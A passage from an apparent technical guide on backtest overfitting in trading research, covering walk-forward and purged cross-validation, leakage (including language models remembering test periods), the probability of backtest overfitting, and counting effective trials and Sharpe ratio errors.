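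$$\alpha T + \beta T \le (p-1) + (T-p+1) = T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \alpha + \beta \le 1.$$

An expanding walk-forward test reaches this limit, apart from the days lost to gaps. Later folds have more training data. In the example, the five models train on five to nine years, or seven on average. But if the tests covered the entire history in time order, the models would train on less than half of it on average, and the first would have no training data.

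Small training sets make a walk-forward test understate the final model's performance, since that model will train on all ten years. They also tend to bias comparisons towards simple models, because complex models usually gain more from extra data. Li therefore recommends plotting each fold's result against the size of its training set instead of reporting only the average.

Another drawback is that the researcher sees only one sequence of events. If the pandemic had struck in 2019, Graziano's walk-forward test would have used those months only for training, and the joined returns would not have included them. A strategy's test score can therefore depend heavily on whether a crisis falls in the first few years or the last few.

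Ordinary cross-validation avoids both problems by giving up time order. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher cuts the history into five blocks and tests on each block a model trained on the other four. Every model trains on 80% of the data and the tests cover 100%. Li's general inequality gives the price:

$$\alpha + \beta \le 1 + \Lambda,$$

where $\Lambda$ is the largest share of the history that any model takes from after one of its own test days. Here $\Lambda$ must be at least 0.8, and it is exactly that for the model tested on the first block, whose training data all come from later. Whether this does any harm depends on how much those later days contain about the test days. If observations are independent and the market never changes, it does none.

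### When test returns become selection data

A researcher who runs one walk-forward test and accepts the result has a valid out-of-sample score. More often, the first result is disappointing, so the researcher changes the features or the length of the training window and runs the test again. After twenty rounds, the test returns have become in-sample data, even though every model was trained only on past data and the code looks correct.

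Selecting on walk-forward results can inflate the score more than selecting on a plain backtest, because the test returns cover fewer years. If the 72 versions of the momentum rule from the first section are independent and have no skill, the best would score 2.41 on average with one year of data and 0.76 over a ten-year backtest. A walk-forward test that reserves the first five of those ten years for training leaves five years of test returns, so the best joined series would score 1.08 on average.

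The remedy is to make every choice using only data from the training window. Graziano does this for the thresholds, which are chosen separately in each fold without using the test year, but not for the two-year window length or the decision to trade this pair. A researcher who wants to compare window lengths can split each training period again, choose the length on the inner split and test only the winner on the following year. Li recommends this kind of nesting, along with a final stretch of data that isn't used for any choice.

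In Nikolopoulos's simulations in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, mentioned in the first section, the best of many worthless rules looked like ordinary noise on separate data. The same held for a tuned machine-learning model. Each search chose the best of 400 settings of a gradient-boosting model (one that adds up many small decision trees) on returns that were pure noise. Of the winning models, 88% passed a 5% test in-sample, but only 4.7% passed on later data not used in the search. Models without real signal therefore pass at about the test's stated 5% rate on later data, provided that the researcher looks at that data only once.

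A clean test can also miss real signals. Nikolopoulos simulated ten years of daily returns in which a large move tended to continue the next day, and reserved the last four years for the test. When the trigger was a move of one standard deviation, the test detected the pattern in 64% of simulations if a tenth of the move carried over to the next day, but in only 16% if a twentieth did. With a trigger of three standard deviations, which daily returns rarely reach, the detection rate stayed between 5% and 7% however strong the effect was, barely above the rate for noise. A failed walk-forward test is therefore weak evidence against a strategy that trades on rare events.

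Nikolopoulos trained a neural network on a fund that tracks the S&P 500, choosing all settings on data from before 2016. On later data, the network beat buying and holding the fund by 0.39% a year, with a p-value of 0.93. It traded more often in volatile periods (89% of days) than in calm ones (69%). This is weak evidence that it had learned to recognize market conditions, because the same procedure produced a similar pattern, 79% against 69%, on simulated returns with no predictable direction.

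### Overlapping labels, purging and embargo

Labels that cover several days leak information across the boundary between training and test data. If the label is the return over the next 20 days, the labels for Monday and Tuesday share 19 of their 20 daily returns. A model trained on Tuesday's label and tested on Monday's has therefore been trained on most of the returns it is asked to predict.

Li demonstrates the effect with 3,000 days of pure noise and a deliberately simple model. The features are four moving averages of past returns, and the forecast for a test day is the label of the most similar training day. Since moving averages change slowly, the most similar day is often a nearby one. Shuffling the observations before dividing them into folds, as is common in other fields, puts training days right next to almost every test day. With five shuffled folds, the forecasts had a correlation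 of 0.32 with the outcomes, although the true value is zero. The correlation was 0.004 when the five folds were unbroken blocks of time.

The leak shrinks as the gap between the training and test days grows. When Li excluded every training day within two days of the test day, the false correlation fell from 0.34 to 0.13. Excluding eight days on each side reduced it to 0.02, and excluding 14 eliminated it.

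Purging deletes the training observations whose labels overlap those of the test block. An embargo removes more days after the block, because features on those days still use data from the test period and because market turbulence persists. *Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data*, a 2022 study of price and trading data, deletes five days on each side of every test block. With a 20-day label and a 20-day embargo, purging and the embargo remove 20 training days before a block in the middle of the history and 40 after it. For ten years of data split into five blocks, that is 60 of 2,016 training days, or 3%.

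In Li's experiment, purging made almost no further difference because only the days near the edges of a 600-day block had close neighbours in the training set. Purging matters more when the blocks are short or the labels cover long periods. Li suggests a gap equal to the label's length plus two or three times the period over which the data remain correlated. If this gap approaches the length of a block, purging removes too much data to be useful.

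A model trained on 2017 to 2024 and tested on 2016 has learned from market conditions that no trader in 2016 could have known. If the market changed between the two periods, an embargo can't correct for that, however long the gap it leaves between training and test data. The model's score measures whether this type of model could have fitted 2016. Only a walk-forward test can show whether someone using it at the time would have made money.

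### Combinatorial purged cross-validation

Combinatorial purged cross-validation (CPCV), which López de Prado introduced in 2018, produces many test histories instead of one. The researcher divides the data into $N$ blocks and chooses $k$ of them for testing. The model trains on the rest, after purging and an embargo around every test block. Repeating this for every choice of test blocks gives $\binom{N}{k}$ splits.

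Each split tests $k$ blocks, so the splits together produce $k\binom{N}{k}$ block results, spread evenly over $N$ blocks. The researcher can therefore assemble

$$\frac{k}{N}\binom{N}{k}$$

complete paths, each containing one test result for every block. *Adaptive hedging horizon and hedging performance estimation* (2023) uses this count to evaluate hedging strategies over a whole history instead of a single test set.

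| Blocks | Test blocks per split | Splits | Paths | Share of data for training, before purging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 15 | 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 2 | 45 | 9 | 80% |
| 10 | 8 | 45 | 36 | 20% |

More paths can mean much smaller training sets. *Hopfield Networks for Asset Allocation* (2024) uses the arrangement in the last row, with a 21-day purge and a 21-day embargo. This arrangement yields 36 paths, but each network trains on only two of the ten blocks, about three and a half years of data.

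All the paths cover the same market days and differ only in which blocks the model was trained on, so they are not independent histories. For a rule with no fitted parameters, such as a fixed moving-average crossing, every path is identical and CPCV adds nothing. For a fitted model, the spread across paths shows how sensitive the result is to the training data. That spread leaves out most of the uncertainty from having only one market history, so dividing it by the square root of 36 would give a standard error that is far too small.

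Repeated splitting helps when the choice of training data matters. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) finds that, on general machine-learning benchmarks, 200 random splits made a performance estimate as precise as one from a test set 5 to 15 times larger, depending on the algorithm. In real data, the gain reached a factor of 11 after 20 splits. These figures are not for time series, and returns that share market shocks probably gain less.

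Researchers can compare the schemes in simulated markets, where they know which strategies have skill. Arian, Norouzi Mobarekeh and Seco (2024), whom Li cites, compared the standard schemes, including CPCV, in a synthetic environment. The results of any such comparison depend on how the designer builds the market. If the market's rules stay the same, purged cross-validation can use nearly all the data at little risk. If the rules drift, training on future data gives cross-validation an advantage that no trader would have.

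CPCV doesn't remove selection bias either. Santoni, Jouanne and Scullin (2026), in *Equity Strategy Backtesting*, describe a commercial platform that uses CPCV test results to guide an automated search, by default through 20 generations of 50 parameter sets. They point out that the winning parameter set's score is still biased upwards, even though every score came from held-out data.

### Leaks that a gap cannot close

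Wrong timestamps cause leaks within a single day, which purging and embargo don't address because they deal with training days that lie too close to test days. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested a rule that buys a stock for one day after good earnings news and sells it short after bad news. When Wang matched headlines to prices by calendar date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. When each headline became visible only at its publication time and the rule traded at the next opening price, it lost 0.067% per trade. The difference came mainly from 178 headlines published after the market closed, which the first version traded at that day's closing price.

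The choice of stocks can also leak future information into a backtest. Wang's benchmark contains 56 companies that are large today. An equal-weighted portfolio of them returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500, because companies that did well were more likely to end up on the list. Any strategy restricted to these stocks inherits part of that advantage.

Researchers can check for such errors in two ways. Nikolopoulos runs the complete research procedure on artificial returns without any signal and rejects the procedure if its walk-forward results are still too good. This catches a misplaced day in the code but not a biased stock list, because the artificial data have no survivorship bias. Wang keeps the real data up to a chosen day and replaces everything after it with random prices and headlines. If any of the model's inputs up to that day change, later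 information has leaked into them. This check found all 48 leaks that Wang had planted when the chosen days were ones on which the model made decisions. When the days were at fixed points in the history, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data.

### Models that remember the test period

In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) also object to holding back recent data because any experienced researcher knows how markets behaved in those years and may, consciously or not, design the strategy accordingly. Language models have the same problem, but it is easier to measure because their training text may include news about the days they trade in the backtest.

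Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. For periods after its training data ended (its knowledge cutoff), the correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval that included zero. A backtest of this model on 2022 would be in-sample even if the researcher had tuned nothing.

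In the most quoted estimate, the Sharpe ratios of trading agents built on language models fall by 51% to 62% after the cutoff. *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a November 2026 survey by Ren, Zhang and colleagues, credits this estimate to *Profit Mirage* (2025), which introduced the FinLake-Bench benchmark for measuring this kind of leakage. The fall is a rough upper limit on the effect of memory, because selection bias and changes in the market also contribute to the difference between earlier and later periods. The Sharpe ratios of the bank strategies in the previous section fell even further after launch, and few if any of those strategies could have used a language model.

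A cleaner comparison keeps the test period the same and changes the model's training data. Ren and colleagues describe ChronoGPT-Instruct, a family of models, each trained only on text published up to a given year. A portfolio based on its forecasts had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two models without this restriction. The restricted models therefore achieved 54% to 62% of the unrestricted models' performance. Knowledge of later events accounts for at most the remaining 38% to 46%, and perhaps less, because the unrestricted models may also be better at interpreting news.

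Instructing a model to disregard later events doesn't stop it from using them. In experiments that Ren and colleagues review, a model given this instruction still named COVID-19 when asked about risks in earnings calls from 2019. Hiding company names only partly helps, because models can infer names and dates from small clues. It can also change the result for another reason. Glasserman and Lin found that trades based on GPT-3.5 earned more in-sample when the headlines had no company names, apparently because the model's general associations with each company had interfered with its assessment of the news.

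The safest test uses only data from after the cutoff. Vendors' stated cutoffs seem to be conservative. One audit in the survey found that, for models released in 2026, the actual cutoffs were three to six months earlier than stated. But a test period of a few months is very short, and even with half a year of returns, the standard error of an annualised Sharpe ratio is 1.4.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

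The schemes above estimate how well a model or procedure performs. Bailey and colleagues ask a different question: when a researcher picks the trial with the best in-sample score, how often does it do worse than the median trial on other data? They call this frequency the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO). Their method for estimating it, combinatorially symmetric cross-validation (CSCV), has six steps:

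1. Put the return series of all $N$ trials side by side in a matrix, with one row per date and one column per trial.
2. Cut the rows into an even number $S$ of equal blocks, keeping the dates in order.
3. Choose half of the blocks as in-sample data and use the other half as out-of-sample data. Do this in every possible way. With 16 blocks there are $\binom{16}{8} = 12{,}870$ splits. (The paper prints 12,780, which is a slip.)
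4. In each split, find the trial with the best in-sample score, then find its rank $r$ among all the trials out of sample, where 1 is the worst and $N$ the best.
5. Convert the rank to a relative rank and then to a logit,

$$\omega = \frac{r}{N+1}, \qquad \lambda = \ln\frac{\omega}{1-\omega}.$$

6. The PBO is the share of splits in which $\lambda$ is zero or negative, that is, in which the winner came no higher than the median.

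For example, a winner that ranks 20th from the bottom among 99 trials has a relative rank of 0.20 and a logit of −1.39, so its split counts towards the PBO. The PBO can be computed without the logit, but the distribution of logits shows whether winners tend to finish just below the median or near the bottom.

CSCV uses only the return series and never retrains a model. It is therefore easy to apply to any kind of strategy, but "in-sample" refers only to the choice among trials. If a model's parameters were fitted to the whole history, its returns in both halves are already contaminated. Building the matrix from walk-forward returns avoids this problem.

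"The Probability of Backtest Overfitting" calls 16 blocks reasonable in most cases. With four years of daily data, each block is one quarter, long enough to preserve most day-to-day patterns. More blocks give more splits but cut through slower patterns.

They tested the method on the 8,800 monthly trading rules from the previous section. On random-walk prices, where the best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, the PBO was 55%. They then added a real effect by raising returns on the first five days of each month. The best rule's Sharpe ratio was then 1.54, but the PBO fell to 13%, so the method distinguished two searches whose best rules had similar Sharpe ratios. The example casts doubt on their suggestion to reject anything with a PBO above 5%, since that threshold would have rejected the real effect.

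In another simulation of 100 worthless trials, they report a PBO close to 100%, but they had shifted each series to give it a Sharpe ratio of exactly zero over the full history. As the previous section explained, this forces a trial that did well in one half to do badly in the other. Without the shift, the winner's rank in the other half is random and the PBO averages about 50%, so a value like the earlier 55% is what a search through noise normally produces. They shift the series in the same way when they check the method's accuracy, so the close agreement they find, with an average error of 2.1 percentage points, applies only under that constraint.

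### What a low PBO leaves open

The PBO can be zero even when the selected strategy loses money. In an example with three trials and four blocks, trial A loses 1% in every block, B loses 2% and C loses 3%, and the score is the average return. For all six ways of choosing two of the four blocks as the in-sample set, A has the best score both in sample and out of sample. Its relative rank out of sample is always 3/4 and its logit is 1.10, so the PBO is zero.

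Trading costs can easily create this pattern. Suppose a hundred versions of a rule with no forecasting ability differ mainly in how often they trade. The version that trades least pays the lowest costs and wins in almost every period, so the PBO is low because costs are predictable. Leakage also lowers the PBO, because a version that uses tomorrow's prices will win in both halves of every split. Bailey and colleagues warn that their method does not check whether a backtest is correct. They also recommend reporting how often the selected trial loses money out of sample, which would be 100% in the three-trial example.

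The opposite error is possible too. If all the trials have the same high Sharpe ratio, the winner's rank is random and the PBO is around 50%, even though any of them would be a good choice.

With only two trials, the PBO turns out to be a familiar quantity. Let $z$ be the t-statistic of the difference between their mean returns over the full history. Across the splits, the difference in the in-sample half, measured in standard errors of the full-history total, is approximately normal with mean $z/2$ and standard deviation $1/2$. The out-of-sample difference is whatever remains of $z$. The winner changes when the two differences have opposite signs, so

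$$\text{PBO} \approx 2\,\Phi(-|z|),$$

which is the two-sided p-value for the hypothesis that the two trials are equally good. It contains no information about whether either is better than holding cash.

The formula also shows how uncertain a PBO can be. For two equally worthless trials, the PBO, like a p-value, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Bailey and colleagues give an estimation error of less than one percentage point for 16 blocks, but their calculation treats the thousands of splits as independent observations. The splits all reuse the same 16 blocks, and another history of the same length could produce a very different PBO.

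The PBO also depends on which trials go into the matrix. Ten worthless trials have a PBO of about 50% on average. If the researcher adds 90 versions with costs so high that they always come last, the winner is still one of the original ten, but it now ranks between 91st and 100th from the bottom in every split. The PBO drops to zero, although the selected strategy is still worthless. Bailey and colleagues therefore ask researchers to include every configuration they seriously tried and none that they expected to fail.

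## Recording the trials and counting the independent ones

The PBO and the deflated Sharpe ratio both depend on which trials go into the calculation. Recording trials during the search takes little effort, but a list rebuilt afterwards will usually be missing many of the failures because the researcher has forgotten or deleted them.

### What counts as a trial

A version of a model counts as a trial if its result could have changed which version the researcher chose. A rule that the researcher tested and abandoned counts, because the researcher would have kept it if it had scored better. If the researcher looks at a rule's returns and then revises it, both the original and the revision count. Rerunning the same deterministic code does not add a trial, and neither does testing a benchmark that nobody could have selected.

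The number of trials depends on how the researcher chooses among the results. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with four possible prompts and three memory settings, which makes 12 configurations. Because language models vary in their answers, the researcher runs each configuration five times and gets 60 return histories. There are 12 trials if the researcher picks the configuration with the best average, but 60 if the researcher may pick the best single run. For independent trials, the expected maximum is 1.67 standard errors with 12 trials and 2.35 with 60. Runs of the same configuration resemble each other, so the expected maximum for the best single run lies between these two figures.

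The same reasoning applies to markets. Testing a rule on nine sectors and reporting the average is one trial, but reporting only the best sector makes it nine.

Repeated runs do not correct for selection. The risk setting for FinMem, one of the trading agents in the review, was chosen because it had the highest cumulative return during the test period. The FinMem paper also reports five repeated trials and a significance test, but neither adjusts for the choice among risk settings. Xu and colleagues examined 18 studies and found none that applied a multiple-testing correction or calculated a deflated Sharpe ratio or a PBO.

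A trial can be scored on a measure other than the Sharpe ratio. The trial record in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* includes every selection of news filters, text encodings, models and baselines, and most of these selections were scored on another measure, such as the correlation between forecasts and returns. They belong in the record because a different result would have led to a different strategy.

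### What the record must hold

The record needs to include each trial's settings, run date and return series, with all the series covering the same dates. It also needs to include failed trials, any revisions made after seeing the results, and the reason for stopping. The reason for stopping matters because a researcher who keeps testing rules until one passes a fixed hurdle will always end up with a rule that passes.

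Bailey and López de Prado (2014) introduced the deflated Sharpe ratio in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*. It can be calculated from summary statistics: the winner's Sharpe ratio, the number, skewness and kurtosis of its returns, the spread of Sharpe ratios across the trials, and an effective number of trials. The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) requires the whole matrix of returns.

| What survives | Deflated Sharpe ratio | PBO | Bootstrap test of the best trial |
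|---|---|---|---|
| Average return of each trial | No | No | No |
| The winner's return series only | No | No | No |
| The winner's series and every trial's Sharpe ratio | Yes, with an assumed effective number | No | No |
| Every trial's returns on the same dates | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most published comparisons of trading agents are in the first row, so a reader can't calculate either measure from them.

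Even a full matrix can mislead if the researcher revised the trials after seeing results. If someone rewrites a prompt in 2025 after studying the agent's losses in 2024, the new prompt's returns for 2024 are in-sample. The record should therefore show when the researcher wrote each version and which results they had seen by then.

Software can do much of the recording. In *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), every strategy the search agent proposes must pass through a single evaluation function, which logs it automatically. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* uses an append-only file and a separate log of every access to the test data. Such systems record only what passes through them. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* discloses that five of its authors had seen average price reactions from early 2026 before designing the study, because they had earlier published a study of news and stock prices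 whose sample overlapped the test period, and no automatic log would have counted that.

### Why correlated trials count for less

Two versions of a rule that differ by one day in a 200-day average will make nearly the same trades. Choosing the better one gives luck very little room. If two worthless trials have correlation $\rho$, the better score exceeds zero on average by

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\pi}}$$

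standard errors. This is 0.56 for independent trials, 0.18 for a correlation of 0.9 and 0.06 for a correlation of 0.99.

With many trials, researchers usually estimate an effective number and put it into the formula for the expected maximum. The simplest estimate is the Kish size, which uses the average correlation $\bar\rho$ between pairs of trials:

$$N_{\text{Kish}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{N^2}{\sum_{i,j}\rho_{ij}}.$$

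The effective sample size, a concept from survey statistics, is the number of independent scores whose average would be as precise as the average of the $N$ correlated scores. It is not guaranteed to also work for the largest score.

Another estimate uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the correlation matrix, which show how much of the trials' total variation lies along each of $N$ uncorrelated directions:

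$$N_{\text{eig}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2} = \frac{N^2}{\sum_{i,j}\rho_{ij}^2}.$$

If the trials are uncorrelated, all the eigenvalues equal 1 and the result is $N$. If the trials are identical, a single eigenvalue equals $N$ and the result is 1. This formula differs from the Kish size only in squaring the correlations.

A researcher can also sort the trials into clusters with similar returns and count the clusters. In López de Prado's version, the researcher converts each correlation between trials into a distance and chooses the number of clusters that separates the trials most cleanly. The researcher then combines each cluster into one portfolio and calculates the spread of Sharpe ratios across those portfolios. This method suits someone who will trade a cluster's portfolio. If they instead trade the best member of a cluster, the number of clusters doesn't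 account for that further selection.

To compare the methods, take two versions of a momentum rule and two versions of a reversal rule (buy what has recently fallen). Versions of the same rule have a correlation of 0.9, and the two families tend to move in opposite directions:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9&-0.4&-0.4\\0.9&1&-0.4&-0.4\\-0.4&-0.4&1&0.9\\-0.4&-0.4&0.9&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The entries add up to 4.4, so the Kish size is 16/4.4, or 3.6. Their squares add up to 8.52, so the eigenvalue method gives 16/8.52, or 1.9. There are clearly two clusters. The best of four worthless trials with these correlations scores 0.84 standard errors on average, almost exactly the same as the best of three independent ones. If the correlation between families is 0.4 instead of −0.4, the order of the methods changes:

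| Correlation between families | Kish size | Eigenvalues | Clusters | Independent trials with the same expected maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 2 | 3.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 | 2.1 |

Negative correlations cause most of the difficulty in counting independent trials. If two families are negatively correlated, one tends to do well when the other does badly, so the researcher is more likely to find a high score than with two unrelated families. Squaring the correlations removes their sign and so misses this effect, while the Kish size overstates it.

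The eigenvalue method works well when the trials form groups of near-copies. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* tests it on 500 worthless strategies arranged in clusters. The estimated number of independent trials is 10.1 with 10 clusters and 107 with 100. The largest absolute t-statistic is within 4% of the predicted value in every arrangement. The paper does not claim that the method works for every pattern of correlation.

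Short histories make the eigenvalue method underestimate the number of independent trials, because chance correlations between unrelated trials also enter the sum of squares. For 1,000 independent trials with 250 returns each, the formula gives about 200. Nikolopoulos reduces this bias by shrinking the estimated correlations towards zero. Santoni and colleagues apply an eigenvalue method to the parameter settings instead of the return correlations, but this measures differences in settings rather than in returns. For example, two distant stop-loss settings produce identical trades if the price never reaches either.

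Anyone who has the full return matrix can skip estimating the effective number of trials. They can simulate many sets of $N$ normal scores with the trials' correlations, average the largest score from each set, and multiply that average by the standard error of a Sharpe ratio. For the matrix above, this gives the 0.84 directly.

### How many trials a hundred backtests are worth

Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, counted the independent trials in searches run by the language models GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5. In each search, a model repeatedly proposed a trading strategy and saw feedback on it, usually about a hundred times. Each search of that length amounted to only 6 to 8 independent return streams by an eigenvalue measure. Depending on the experiment, between 42% and 69% of the proposals had returns with a correlation of at least 0.95 with those of an earlier proposal.

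The Kish sizes for the same searches are much larger, from 10 to 32. If all the correlations were positive, this would be impossible under the eigenvalue formula above, since squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller and the eigenvalue count could never be below the Kish size. The searches must therefore contain many pairs of strategies that move in opposite directions. In a typical search of 103 trials, a Kish size of 23 implies an average correlation of only 0.03, while an eigenvalue count of 7 implies correlations with a typical size of 0.37, some positive and some negative. (Another common eigenvalue formula, based on entropy, never gives a lower count than this one, so it would imply correlations at least as large.)

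Seven is probably too low to use in the expected maximum, though "a hundred trials are worth seven" is a fair description of how repetitive the searches were. The four-trial example has the same mixture of near-copies and opposites, and the eigenvalue method undercounted its independent trials by a third. Gençay also counts 22 to 44 distinct hypotheses per search from the strategies' definitions. He keeps the full number of trials for the hurdle, which makes it 0.19 to 0.36 higher in annualised Sharpe ratio than an effective number would.

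### The spread of the trials' Sharpe ratios

The number of trials determines how many standard deviations above average the luckiest one should be. To turn this into a Sharpe ratio, the researcher multiplies it by the spread of the trials' scores:

$$SR_0 = \sqrt{V}\; E[\max\nolimits_N],$$

where $V$ is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across trials. The hurdle $SR_0$ is proportional to the spread but grows only slowly with $N$. Doubling the spread raises it as much as going from 10 trials to about 700, so an error in the spread can matter more than a large error in the count.

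Correlation between trials reduces the spread of their Sharpe ratios as well as the effective number of trials, so a researcher can easily correct for it twice. Suppose that 100 worthless strategies all invest in stocks, and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. With five years of data, each Sharpe ratio has a standard error of 0.45. Half of that variance is luck that all the strategies share, which doesn't move their Sharpe ratios apart, so the spread is only 0.32. Multiplying this by 2.53, the factor for 100 trials, gives the correct hurdle of 0.80. If the researcher also replaces 100 with the Kish size of 2, the hurdle drops to 0.16. The eigenvalue count of 3.9 gives 0.33, which is still far too low. The observed spread already accounts for correlation that is common to all trials. A reduced count is appropriate when the trials come in groups of near-copies.

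Near-copies can also distort the spread. If a researcher has 30 trials and adds 30 near-copies of an average one, the spread falls by 30%. The factor for the number of trials rises from 2.07 to 2.35, but the hurdle still falls by about 21%, so an automated search can lower its own hurdle by adding such copies. Near-copies of an extreme trial widen the spread instead.

Hopeless trials also widen the spread of Sharpe ratios. For example, 45 worthless trials on five years of data give a hurdle of 1.0. Adding five versions with trading costs so high that their Sharpe ratios are all −3 more than doubles the spread and raises the hurdle to 2.3. Hopeless versions therefore make the hurdle harder to clear, even though they make the PBO look better, as the previous section showed. *What survives honest evaluation?* leaves out an "oracle" strategy that its authors planted as a demonstration, because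 its extreme Sharpe ratio would have distorted the spread. This fits the definition of a trial, since nobody would have selected the oracle.

Some trials have no Sharpe ratio, for example because the researcher kept only the settings. Gençay includes these in the count but not in the spread. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals from language models, could rerun only seven of its trials, all variants of the selling rule, and estimated the spread from those. The paper calls this an approximation because the other trials also varied the buying rule and the limit on position size. Seven values give a very rough estimate. Even if they were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true spread would run from 0.6 to 2.2 times the estimate. Variants that share a buying rule are also likely to have similar Sharpe ratios, which would understate the spread and make the hurdle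 too low.

### A worked hurdle: 545 trials and 139 days

*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* had recorded 545 trials by the time it tested its trading strategies, but most had no Sharpe ratio, so it could not calculate the variance across trials. It instead used the variance that sampling error alone would produce. Lo's formula gives a standard deviation of 0.085 for 139 daily returns. Multiplying this by 3.08, the factor for 545 independent trials, gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 per day, or about 4 annualised.

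An advantage of this variance is that near-copies and hopeless trials can't change it. The hurdle is so high mainly because the test was short; even with only 20 trials, it would be 2.6 annualised. Later exploratory work brought the record to 1,620 trials, which raises the hurdle only to about 4.6.

Counting all 545 trials sets too high a hurdle for this test. The researchers chose their models and filters on data from 2025 and kept the 2026 test data locked until they had fixed the plan, so those choices could not have favored strategies that were lucky in the test period. Only comparing strategies on the test data could have done that. Counting just the 12 portfolios in the main results gives a hurdle of 2.3. The best of those portfolios had a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 after costs and most of the others lost money, so the conclusion that no strategy passes still holds.

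### When the history is lost

Often nobody knows how many versions of a model came before the one presented, but the researcher can still put limits on the number. Surviving files and old versions of the code give a lower limit. The number of possible combinations of settings, or the number of backtests the computers could have run in the time available, gives an upper limit. When the correlations between trials are unknown, Nikolopoulos recommends assuming the worst case, in which all the trials are independent.

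A table can then show how far the conclusion depends on the unknown inputs. Suppose that a seller offers a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years and no trial record. The hurdle would be:

| Independent trials | Spread 0.30 | Spread 0.45 (sampling error alone) | Spread 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 1.13 | 1.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 1.46 | 1.95 |
| 10,000 | 1.16 | 1.73 | 2.32 |

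If the spread is 0.45, a seller would need about 1,400 independent worthless trials for the best score to average 1.5. This can reassure a buyer who knows that the seller adjusted a few settings by hand, but it means little if the seller used an automated search.

When even rough limits are impossible, the researcher can restrict the claim to the known trials. In *QuantCortex*, Chan and Lee (2026) studied a strategy that rotates among six exchange-traded funds, without knowing how many trials had preceded it. They calculated no deflated Sharpe ratio and described their confidence intervals as conditional on the strategies in the study. They could still measure how accounting rules affect a backtest by applying different rules to the same trading decisions. In a second study of four types of strategy in two markets, removing trading costs raised the average annual return by 0.57 to 1.81 percentage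 points. The number of earlier trials matters much less for such a comparison than for a claim that the strategy will make money.

### Trials made by other people

A researcher's own record leaves out the trials other people have run on the same data. Harvey and Liu note that researchers have tried at least 316 factors to explain differences in stock returns, and the true number is higher because failed attempts rarely get published. Harvey and Liu therefore treat the number of previous tests as an assumption the analyst must make. For someone who has run 20 independent trials, adding those 316 raises the expected best t-statistic from 1.9 to 2.9.

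Whether to count other researchers' trials depends on how the idea arose. If a researcher tests a momentum rule because momentum worked in published studies of US stocks, testing it on the same stocks and years repeats a selection that others have already made. The researcher should either count the earlier trials or test the rule on data that the earlier researchers did not have. If the earlier results played no part in the choice of rule, those trials add no selection bias to this one test. But an investor who reads a hundred such papers and buys the strategy with the best backtest has selected from all of them. Similarly, a firm that lets ten researchers search the same database and funds the strategy with the highest score has selected from all their results. In both cases, the count should include all the trials behind every candidate, including the rejected ones.

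## The error of a Sharpe ratio when returns are not normal

The hurdles in the previous section relied on Lo's standard error, which assumes that returns are independent and normally distributed. Many strategies instead make a little money most of the time and occasionally lose a lot. For these, Lo's formula underestimates the standard error of the Sharpe ratio.

### Skewness and kurtosis

A fund that sells insurance against market falls might gain 1% in 19 months out of 20, on average, and lose 9% in the other. Its mean return would be 0.5% a month and its standard deviation 2.18%, giving a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.23 and an annualised one of 0.79. A strategy with normal returns and the same mean and standard deviation would have the same ratio but would almost never lose 9% in a month.

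Two further statistics describe the difference. If $r$ is the return, $\mu$ its mean and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, then

$$\gamma_3 = \frac{E[(r-\mu)^3]}{\sigma^3}, \qquad \gamma_4 = \frac{E[(r-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4}$$

are the skewness and the kurtosis. Cubing preserves the sign of a deviation, so rare large losses make the skewness negative and rare large gains make it positive. The fourth power gives extreme returns of either sign a very large weight. A normal distribution has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3, while the insurance fund has −4.1 and 18.

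Some programs report excess kurtosis, which is the kurtosis minus 3, and users often confuse the two. The PyPI page for *jsharpe*, a Python library that implements the tests in this section, labels an input "excess kurtosis", but the code requires ordinary kurtosis.

### The standard error with both terms

An estimated Sharpe ratio is off because the sample mean is off, because the sample standard deviation is off, or both. For small errors, with $s$ the per-period ratio,

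$$\hat s - s \approx \frac{\hat\mu-\mu}{\sigma} - \frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{\hat\sigma^2-\sigma^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

With $n$ independent returns, the first fraction has variance $1/n$, the last has variance $(\gamma_4-1)/n$, and their covariance is $\gamma_3/n$. Combining them gives

$$\text{se}(s) \approx \sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma_3 s+\frac{\gamma_4-1}{4}s^2}{n}}.$$

For normal returns this reduces to Lo's formula. According to *Testing Sharpe ratio* (2019), Mertens derived the longer version in 2002.

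The skewness term has a minus sign, so negative skewness increases the error of a strategy with a positive ratio. If the insurance fund's sample happens to contain few bad months, the mean is too high and the standard deviation too low, and both raise the ratio. Too many bad months have the opposite effect. With positive skewness the two errors partly cancel, because a lucky large gain raises the standard deviation along with the mean. The kurtosis term is always positive, since extreme returns make the standard deviation harder to estimate.

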